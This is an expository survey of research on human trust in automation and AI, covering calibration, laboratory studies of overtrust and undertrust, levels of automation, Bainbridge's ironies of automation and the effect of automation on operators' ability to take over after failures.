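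Benk and Sokol raise a more fundamental objection, that well-calibrated trust can still lead to a bad decision. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. She takes it, but it has no trees to shelter under, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool's claim about distance was perfectly calibrated, but distance was not the main thing she needed to consider. She might have done better to wait, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

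They argue that calibration makes sense only for what decision theorists call small-world problems, where people can list the options, the possible states of the world and the consequences. In large-world problems, some of these are unknown and perhaps unknowable. Calibration requires three things that such problems may lack:

- There must be a fact about whether the machine's output was correct.
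- The standard for judging it must stay put, whereas advice from an AI system can change what a person wants.
- The question must already be settled, so that the only thing left to decide is whether to accept the answer.

Following a machine's advice is only one way to handle uncertainty. Benk and Sokol draw on Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's list of ways people simplify decisions in advance, such as adopting a rule, taking small reversible steps, and delegating. Trust calibration helps a person judge whether a delegate deserves the job, but the person must first decide whether to delegate at all. Benk and Sokol want researchers to study how people and AI systems can define a problem together.

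One answer is that calibration needs a more careful formal treatment, such as the one Guo and colleagues provide. Hullman and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that many experiments on AI-assisted decisions don't fully specify the decision problem and so can't support firm claims about how well people did. Benk and Sokol reply that this confirms their case, because the formal treatment works only once someone has settled the goals and options. They also admit that judging a decision by its process would sometimes mean calling the injured hiker's choice a success, which most people would find absurd.

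They are right that the checking formula is no use to someone who can't say what would count as an error. If a company asks an AI agent to improve its relations with suppliers, two managers may disagree about whether it succeeded, and neither will be able to assign a value to p. But the distinction between small and large worlds does not match the one between old automation and new AI. Lee and See thought trust mattered most in situations that nobody had anticipated and no procedure covered, and those are not small worlds. The older cases do have a clear standard of failure. The two Fords should not have hit the vehicles in front of them, and people could know that without a complete list of possible road conditions.

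Benk and Sokol claim only that researchers use calibration beyond its proper scope, not that trust is irrelevant. An operator can also split a large problem into parts. The hiker could reasonably trust the tool about distance and distrust it about safety in a storm. Such specific trust would not tell her which path to take, but it would stop her from treating the shortest path as the safest.

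## Laboratory experiments on overtrust and undertrust

The hiker's choice is hard to judge as right or wrong because people could disagree about what she should have been trying to achieve. Laboratory researchers avoid this difficulty by choosing tasks with a known right answer and making the machine fail on purpose. They can then count how often people follow the machine when it is wrong and how often people overrule it when it is right.

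### Faults in a simulated milk plant

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated pasteurisation plants like the one Lee and Moray used. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes a rebuilt version. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as output, cooler milk recirculates, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to maximise output.

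In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, participants ran two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply when it failed to respond accurately on trial 26, and again on trial 40.

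Trust was slow to recover after a fault. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports that both brief and continuous faults affected trust for several trials. According to Jieun Lee, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even while the fault continued. Presumably operators learned to work around a fault once they expected it.

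Whether the first drop in trust was an overreaction depends on whether faults are independent. Suppose a pump has run for 25 trials without a fault, and the operator began with no idea how reliable such pumps are. A standard Bayesian estimate, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, puts the chance of a fault on the next trial at 1 in 27, or about 4 percent. If a fault then occurs, the estimate rises to 2 in 28, or about 7 percent. A large loss of trust seems out of proportion when the pump still looks more than 90 percent reliable. But this estimate assumes that faults are independent, and a real pump can break and keep faulting, so an operator who takes one fault as a sign of more to come may be right.

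A companion paper, *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic control when disturbances made manual control difficult. The rest kept manual control even when this led to a catastrophic failure. One possible explanation is that people controlling a process by hand see the trouble as a problem they are about to solve.

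In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, even a fault with no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators who distrusted one function of a component also trusted its other function less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component. They used automation more and monitored it less when they trusted it. Lee's thesis also reports that operators more often checked the controllers they distrusted.

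These plant experiments were small. Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's with 12 male students, more than the original had, and failed to reproduce the finding that faith is the best predictor of trust at first. Dependability was the best predictor throughout. Trust again fell after faults, and a run without errors restored it. Her participants used automatic control more than the original ones did, which she attributes to how common automation has become since the 1980s. But the two groups also came from different countries, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of time.

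### Why one failure outweighs one success

Yang and colleagues measured how trust changes after each encounter with a machine that fails often. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then tested their memory 40 times, each time with a picture they had seen beside one they had not. In each test, participants chose the picture they thought they had seen, saw which one an "image recognition algorithm" suggested, chose again and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the algorithm on a sliding scale from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

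Failures lowered trust by more than successes raised it. Averaging alone explains much of this difference, which psychologists often call a negativity bias. If an aid is right 90 percent of the time, someone who keeps a running average of its record must lower her estimate nine times as far after a failure as she raises it after a success, because successes come nine times as often. If the two changes were equal, her estimate would keep rising.

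In another of Yang and colleagues' results, participants more clearly misjudged the algorithm. Wrong advice lowered their trust more when their final answer was also wrong than when they had overruled the advice and answered correctly, although the algorithm had performed equally badly in both cases. Correct advice also raised trust more when participants' own first answer had been wrong. That makes sense if they were rating how much they needed the algorithm, but not if they were rating how good it was.

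### Failures that operators miss

An operator can lose trust in a failing machine only if she notices the failure. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments, with 40 people in total, to test whether operators would notice. Participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions.

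*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes what appears to be the first of the experiments, with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which the pointer on one of four gauges drifted from its normal position. If the automation caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed it. If it did not, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. The automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some participants and 9 for others, and for the rest it alternated between 14 and 9.

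Participants whose automation varied in reliability soon detected more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey puts their average at 82 percent, compared with 33 percent for participants whose automation stayed equally reliable throughout. The level of that constant reliability made no significant difference. People who had to catch seven malfunctions in each block did about as poorly as people who had to catch two. The researchers had predicted that unchanging automation would lead people to make up their minds about it too early, and the result fits that explanation better than the common idea that operators become complacent because a machine is very reliable.

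In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters shut the automation off. The constant group improved but never caught up. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the automation's pattern, so the experiments show that people divided their attention poorly.

Two details of the procedure weaken the case that participants were complacent. The experimenters told them to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks while also supervising the automation, so participants could reasonably have looked mostly at those tasks. Malfunctions also corrected themselves after ten seconds if nobody caught them, so a participant who missed one saw no consequence and learned nothing from it, a small example of the trap Lee and See describe. Neither detail explains the difference between the groups, though, because both followed the same procedure.

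### Following wrong instructions

*Does automation bias decision-making?*, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), separated errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's recommendation although other information contradicts it. Eighty students did a simulated flight task that included watching gauges. Half had an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The experimenters told everyone that the gauges themselves were always accurate.

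When the aid failed to report a real event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. The first result is stronger evidence because the unaided group's performance shows that the events were easy to spot. The 65 percent figure has no such baseline, since students without an aid could not receive false instructions, but the correct gauges were on the screen the whole time.

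A description alone can make people follow a machine more often. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, asked 41 students to look at simulated radar images for one second each and say whether they contained an enemy target. An aid displayed its confidence that a target was present as 75, 50 or 25 percent, and these figures were accurate. Half the students read that the aid was highly advanced with superior test scores, and half that it was obsolete with inferior ones. With clear images, the description made no significant difference. With poor images and a confidence of 75 percent, students who read that the aid was advanced reported a target in an average of 20.3 of 24 images, compared with 17.8 for those who read that it was obsolete.

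Some of the behavior that Spain and Bliss count as a harm of displaying high confidence was good judgment. At the 75 percent level, a student who could make out nothing in the image would do best to answer "target" every time, because she would be right in 18 cases out of 24. At the 50 percent level, this reasoning no longer justifies answering "target", because a target was as likely to be absent as present. Students with the "expert" aid still reported more targets than the others did, and they gave false alarms for 68 percent of the empty images, compared with 58 percent for the others.

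### A robot guide and a car on a test track

Students at a screen have little to lose, so Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) tried to simulate a dangerous situation in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room, taking an efficient route for half of them and making a mistake on the way for the other half. While the participant was in the room, the experimenters filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot stood outside the room, pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. The participant could instead leave by the door she had come in through, which had exit signs.

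All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had watched it make mistakes minutes earlier. The researchers ran smaller follow-up tests in which the robot made worse mistakes. Even when it pointed into a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

Following the robot in the main experiment was less foolish than it sounds, because the robot pointed towards an exit, and a building's staff might well use a guide robot to direct people to a better route. Participants also knew that the robot belonged to the experimenters. Some may have suspected that the emergency was part of the study and followed the robot to cooperate. The dark room test is better evidence of overtrust, but it had fewer participants.

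*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, published by Trent Victor and colleagues in 2018, describes the Volvo test mentioned in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Drivers on a test track supervised a car that steered and braked very reliably until it met an obstacle it would not avoid, either a stationary car or a large bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed, although they had been told to supervise the car and were looking at the obstacle. They wrongly expected the car to deal with it. The camera that watches a BlueCruise driver's eyes would not have detected this mistake, because it measures where the driver is looking, not what she expects the car to do.

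### Whether expertise protects people

In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, every airline pilot who received a false alert of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong. In interviews, the same pilots had said they would not shut down an engine on such an alert alone.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers supplied a suggested grade for each mammogram, which they falsely attributed to an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

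| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. That group had only five radiologists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. The figures also compare two sets of images, not the same radiologists with and without advice. Good suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column while bad ones lowered those in the right-hand column, and the table can't show how much each contributed to the gap. The radiologists also had no patient waiting and no colleague to read the images after them, a step many screening programmes require.

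### Giving up on an algorithm

People also reject machines that are more accurate than their own judgment. In *Algorithm aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business-school students had done, based on their applications. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes more accurately. Before an official round with money at stake, participants chose whether to be paid for the model's accuracy or for a person's, usually their own.

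In the first of the five studies, roughly two-thirds of participants who had not watched the model forecast chose it, compared with about a quarter of those who had. Seeing the model make mistakes put people off it even when they had seen the model and the human side by side and could tell that the model's errors were smaller. Seeing human errors put people off human forecasts much less. The participants were mainly online workers and visitors to a university laboratory. They stood to lose only small bonuses, but rejecting the model did cost them real money.

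Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) seem to have found the reverse, as their title, *Algorithm appreciation*, implies. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everybody received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved:

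weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 160 pounds, is advised 180 and settles on 169 has given the advice a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from the human source.

The two findings are mostly compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was, so they resemble the people in Dietvorst's experiments who had not yet seen the model err, most of whom also chose the model. People apparently start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes, much as trust in Lee and Moray's pump rose slowly and then fell.

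The results also depend on how trust is measured. A person who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 still trusts her own guess slightly more. If she had to choose one or the other, as in Dietvorst's experiments, she would choose her own. The same opinion would therefore count as appreciation when measured by weight and aversion when measured by choice. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among national-security professionals, who discounted advice from any source and were less accurate as a result.

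People can prefer algorithmic advice to human advice and still give it too little weight. If two estimates have independent errors, the most accurate mixture weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance. Suppose an algorithm's typical error is half the size of a participant's. Its error variance is then a quarter of hers, so the best weight for its advice is 0.8. A participant who gives the advice a weight of 0.45 is underusing it, even if she would give human advice less weight.

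Feedback may also explain why some laboratories find overtrust and others undertrust. Dietvorst and colleagues, who found undertrust, showed people the machine's errors. Dratsch's radiologists did not learn which suggestions were wrong, and the malfunctions that Parasuraman's participants missed disappeared on their own. Robinette's robot is an exception, because people saw its errors and still followed it minutes later. Perhaps a person in smoke has no time to compare alternatives, whereas a confident forecaster can already use her own forecast instead.

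### Whether people and machines do better together

Errors from overtrust and undertrust could cancel out or add up. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It drew 370 comparisons from them and expressed each as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how much the scores vary.

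People working with a machine did clearly better than people working alone (g = 0.64). On average, though, they did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the machine (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of ten points, that would be a loss of about 2.3 points.

The average combines opposite effects. Adding the AI improved people's performance when they were better than the AI on their own (g = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to take advice on it.

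That second figure implies that, on balance, people who make the final decision rely too little on an AI that outperforms them, or rely on it in the wrong places. In a task where the AI gives an answer and the person decides, someone who always accepted the answer would score exactly as well as the AI. A team that scores below the AI must therefore have overruled correct answers more often than it corrected wrong ones, as Ben did among the three imaginary doctors, even if it also accepted some of the AI's mistakes. As machines improve, they will outperform their human partners more often.

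Which comparison matters depends on the decision. A hospital that isn't allowed to let software diagnose patients unsupervised should look at how much better doctors do with the AI than without it. A company deciding whether a human reviewer is worth the salary should compare the reviewer and AI together with the AI alone.

Most of these experiments used older decision aids, such as image classifiers and risk scores. In decision tasks, a person and machine together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Only about one comparison in ten involved creating something, such as text or a picture. In those, the pair did slightly better than either alone, but the result was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The meta-analysis therefore covers very little of how people use chatbots and agents.

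Later trials of language models as aids to physicians have had mixed results. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those with GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent, and those with only their usual reference sources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2025 trial by the same group, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients, a task with fewer clear-cut answers. The physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as the model alone.

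The result was much worse with the general public. In 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues published a randomised study in *Nature Medicine* that asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong in a medical scenario and where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when given the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent. This was no better than people using whatever they would normally use at home. Participants often left out symptoms, and the models' replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Much of the loss therefore occurred before anyone decided whether to rely on an answer, so better-calibrated trust would have recovered only part of it.

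### Surrender to a chatbot

Language models give advice in fluent prose, with reasons, which might make people more likely to accept their mistakes. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations raised their trust but not its resolution, because they became more confident without getting any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

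In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school measured what people do with a chatbot's answers. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own", as quoted in The Straits Times. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and the solver has to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The correct answer is five minutes, and the tempting wrong one is 100. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others, always with confidence.

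In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people solving puzzles could consult a chatbot, and they did so on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, having the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 points when the chatbot was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Those who consulted it accepted its wrong answers about four times in five. They also felt more confident than people working alone, including when the answer was wrong. In the third experiment, payment for correct answers and immediate feedback made people more accurate, but their accuracy still depended on whether the chatbot was right.

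The word "surrender" may be too harsh for some of this. If the 25-point gain from right answers and the 15-point loss from wrong ones stay the same, the chatbot improves a person's average score whenever it is right more than 37.5 percent of the time, since 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. Chatbots outside the laboratory solve such puzzles far more often than that, so participants who had used one before had good reason to trust this one. It is harder to justify their extra confidence after wrong answers, or their failure to check answers when checking takes half a minute.

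In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians in Pakistan would follow a chatbot's incorrect advice. They randomly assigned 44 physicians to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers gave one group sound recommendations for all six cases and planted errors in three of the other group's recommendations.

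The physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment the gap was 14 points. Since both groups received the same advice on half the cases, the loss on the flawed cases was presumably about twice that. The design is stronger than Dratsch's in one respect, because both groups saw the same cases and only the advice differed. But both groups received advice, so the trial measures the harm from errors and not whether the physicians would have been better off without ChatGPT. The trial was also small and was released before peer review.

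Most of these medical results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such cases, so following them blindly does less harm, but users also have fewer chances to discover that they should not follow them blindly.

### What a laboratory can't reproduce

Nearly all of these experiments used machines that failed far more often than anyone would tolerate in real use. Parasuraman's automation missed at least one malfunction in eight. Dratsch's made-up system was wrong on 12 of 40 test images, and the flawed version of ChatGPT was wrong on three of six cases.

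Studying failures at a realistic rate would be prohibitively expensive. If a machine fails once in 10,000 uses and each participant uses it 100 times, the experimenter needs 100 participants to expect a single failure and 10,000 to expect a hundred. Victor's test-track study avoided this problem by letting the car work almost faultlessly and then staging one failure for each driver. This gives one observation per driver after perhaps half an hour of good performance, whereas a commuter may have had two years of it.

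Participants in the other experiments also used automation only briefly. Yang's finished in about half an hour, while Lee and Moray's took part over three days, which is long for the field. Parasuraman and colleagues saw monitoring deteriorate after about 20 minutes, but experiments this short can't show whether it keeps deteriorating for months, levels off or recovers after a scare, or how operators' own skills fade.

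Participants in laboratory experiments also usually have little at stake. Spain and Bliss's students searched for enemy targets in return for course credit, and Yang and colleagues paid participants ten dollars plus a bonus of up to five. By the checking formula, someone who loses almost nothing from an error has little reason to check for one, so a participant who accepts bad advice may be acting sensibly. Robinette used smoke to raise the apparent stakes, but no ethics committee would allow researchers to expose participants to a real fire.

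The low stakes of laboratory experiments probably make people more careless than they would be at work, while the frequent failures probably make them more alert, since they have just seen the machine go wrong. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 65 percent of false instructions that Skitka's students followed and the four in five wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants accepted are not reliable forecasts for a cockpit or a clinic. Differences between groups in the same experiment are safer to generalise, because both groups faced the same stakes and artificial setting. For example, the findings that people miss more failures when automation always behaves the same way, and that they abandon a forecasting model more readily after watching it err, are more likely to hold outside the laboratory than any of the percentages.

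## How dividing work between people and machines affects safety

In most laboratory experiments on trust, the experimenters divide the work in advance. The machine monitors gauges or diagnoses a disease, for example, and the person checks its output. In real systems, designers decide how to divide the work, and their decision affects both how often the machine fails and how likely a person is to notice. Designers have had formal schemes for making this decision since the 1950s.

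### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared people with the machines of the day. Fitts and his colleagues thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from examples and exercising judgment. They thought machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating a routine, calculating and doing many things at once. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts that engineers later nicknamed this the MABA-MABA list, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

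A designer uses the list by assigning each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. Some entries are out of date, since software now recognises many patterns better than people do, but a designer could update those. The more serious problem is that the person is left with everything the machine can't do, plus the job of watching the machine. That job goes to the person regardless of who would do it better, and people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens.

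### Levels and stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the choice between person and machine with a scale. In a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, they set out ten levels, which later researchers usually state like this:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
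| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts regardless of the person |

A level 5 machine acts only if the operator approves, while a level 6 machine acts unless the operator overrides it, so if the operator is away, only the level 6 machine goes ahead. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), the record of a forum, calls the first arrangement "management by consent" and the second "management by exemption".

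The ten levels mostly describe who makes a decision, but a machine can also help before and after it. So in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. In a hospital, an alarm can draw attention to an abnormal symptom, one program can combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, another can recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump can deliver it. The hospital could automate the diagnosis completely and still leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

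Parasuraman and his co-authors accepted high levels of automation in the first two stages, provided the machine was reliable. They were more cautious about automating decisions with serious consequences, because a person who never makes such decisions may be unable to make them when the machine can't.

### A car and a coding agent

The four stages can describe both Ford's BlueCruise and Claude Code, an Anthropic program that writes and edits software on a user's computer. The table covers BlueCruise in its hands-free mode and Claude Code in a mode that requires the user to approve each change.

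| Stage | BlueCruise | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: sensors and maps track the road, though the driver must watch it too | High: it searches the project and chooses which files to read |
| Analysing it | High for lanes and moving traffic, unreliable for stationary vehicles at speed | High: it works out why a test is failing |
| Deciding | About level 7 for steering and speed; the driver decides when to step in | Level 5: it proposes an edit or a command and waits |
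| Acting | High: it steers, accelerates and brakes | High once the user approves |

A user can turn off Claude Code's requests for approval, which moves its decisions from level 5 to about level 7. The level therefore depends on the configuration, and two programmers using the same product may be doing quite different jobs.

The stages also fit an agent less well than a car, because an agent may go through all four hundreds of times in an hour. A user who approves every command and one who approves a single plan at the start are both at level 5, but the second has checked far less of what the agent does.

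The car industry has its own scale, set by the engineering society SAE, which runs from 0 to 5. BlueCruise is at level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver supervises throughout. At level 3, the driver may stop watching until the car signals the driver to take over. Gillespie, in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, reports that the law commissions of England and Scotland consider such levels legally meaningless. In their view, a vehicle either drives itself or doesn't. If it does, the organisations that supply and maintain the driving system should be responsible for it. Otherwise, the driver should be.

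### Levels for AI agents

Researchers have recently proposed similar scales for AI agents, and the scales can rank the same agent very differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much the AI model controls what the program does next. Its scale runs from models whose output has no effect on the program's course to models that write and run new code.

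Claude Code can write and run new code, so it is at the top of Mitchell's scale even if the user approves every command. On Feng's scale, a user who approves every command is an approver at most, and she becomes an observer if she turns off the approval requests. Mitchell's scale is more useful for judging how much damage an agent could do if nobody were paying attention, while Feng's is better for judging whether a person is likely to catch a mistake.

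But Feng's levels describe what the user is supposed to do. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading is at most an observer. *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), has the same limitation. Their scale names the role of the AI, from tool to independent agent, and links each role to the capabilities that make it possible. A capable model lets a designer give the user less to do, but the designer can still choose to give her more.

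### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied people running industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the tasks left to operators after automation make such a bad job. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, yet they leave operators every task they don't know how to automate, and these tend to be the hard ones. Operators also have to check that the automation is working properly, even though the company installed it because it controls the plant better than they do.

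When the automation can't handle a situation, the operator has to take over, and by then she may have lost the skill and knowledge she needs. Control skills fade without practice. An operator who used to bring a temperature smoothly to its target may now overshoot, wait to see what happens and then correct too far the other way. People also learn how a plant behaves by controlling it. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack them.

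The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge noticed that operators who controlled a process by hand would come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over from a failed controller doesn't get that time. The controller may also have masked the problem. If it compensates for a slow leak, the readings stay normal until it can't compensate any more, and the operator has to take over when the leak is at its worst.

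People who leave a task to a machine can have trouble taking over when it fails, which human factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris demonstrated it in 1995 with people who made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. When the system failed, people who had left the decisions entirely to it took longer to decide for themselves. They also had less situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what is going on, an understanding of it and the ability to anticipate what comes next. Those who had kept a share of the decisions did better.

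Lost skill and lost awareness need different remedies, because skill fades over months and awareness within seconds. Regular practice keeps up a pilot's ability to fly by hand, but it doesn't help her know what the autopilot did while she was reading a chart.

Bainbridge's last irony is that employers must spend more on training people to intervene when automation is more successful, because people then have to intervene less often. Simulators help, but instructors can only program faults that somebody has anticipated.

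### A better machine with a worse monitor

The ironies suggest that improving a machine may make a system less safe than the machine's own figures would indicate. Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 tasks and the person monitoring it catches 90 percent of the failures. The number that gets past both of them is:

uncaught failures = tasks × failure rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 tasks and its operator catches 90 percent of the failures. In a million tasks there will be 1,000 failures, of which 100 go uncaught. The company then buys a machine that fails once in 10,000 tasks. The operator now hardly ever sees a failure and catches only 30 percent of them, so 70 of the 100 failures per million tasks go uncaught. The new machine fails one-tenth as often, but the whole system is only about 1.4 times safer. If she had kept catching 90 percent, only ten failures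 would have gone uncaught.

The system still improved, and in this example it could not have got worse. Even if the operator stopped monitoring altogether, 100 failures would get through, the same as before. With a smaller improvement in the machine, the system could become less safe. A machine that fails once in 5,000 tasks has 200 failures per million, so if she catches fewer than half of them, more than 100 get through.

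Monitoring also becomes poor value, as the checking formula implies. At 10 pence per task, the company pays about £111 to prevent each failure with the old machine and about £3,333 with the new one. A manager who sees those figures might reasonably remove the operator or conclude that she needs a different job.

These catch rates are invented, and it is uncertain how steeply real ones fall as failures become rarer. In Parasuraman's gauge-monitoring experiments, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, its failure rate made no significant difference to the share of failures people caught, but even the lowest failure rate tested was high. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) tested rarer events by asking people to look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when only one bag in a hundred did.

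Catch rates may also fall even if operators stay fully alert. Engineers tend to fix a machine's obvious failures first, because people notice and report those. The remaining failures are likely to be subtler, so operators might catch a smaller share of them.

### The higher the tree

More automation should improve performance while the machine works and worsen it when the machine fails. Wickens named this general pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested this prediction by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

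One system counted as more automated than another if it had a higher level of automation at the same stage, or covered later stages as well. This ranking doesn't measure how much more automated one system is than another. It also can't rank a system that only analyses information, but does so completely, against one that gives a little help with decisions, though none of the 18 experiments involved such a comparison.

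For each experiment the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. With three degrees of automation there are three pairs to compare. If the more automated system did better in every pair, tau is 1. If it did better in two pairs and worse in one, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33, and if it did worse in all three, tau is −1. These were the averages:

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
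|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages fit the lumberjack effect, since lower workload is a benefit. But the evidence is thinner on failures than on routine work. Five of the nine experiments found that more automation made people worse at taking over, three found essentially no relation and one found the opposite. Tau also does not measure the size of a difference, so we cannot tell from −0.34 how much worse people became.

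Most usefully for designers, the researchers suggested that the harm is greatest when automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, average tau after a failure was −0.90. A plausible explanation is that people have to work out what is going on when they choose an action themselves, but not when they accept a machine's choice. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when a computer found and identified the target but they kept the final decision to release a weapon than they did under full automation.

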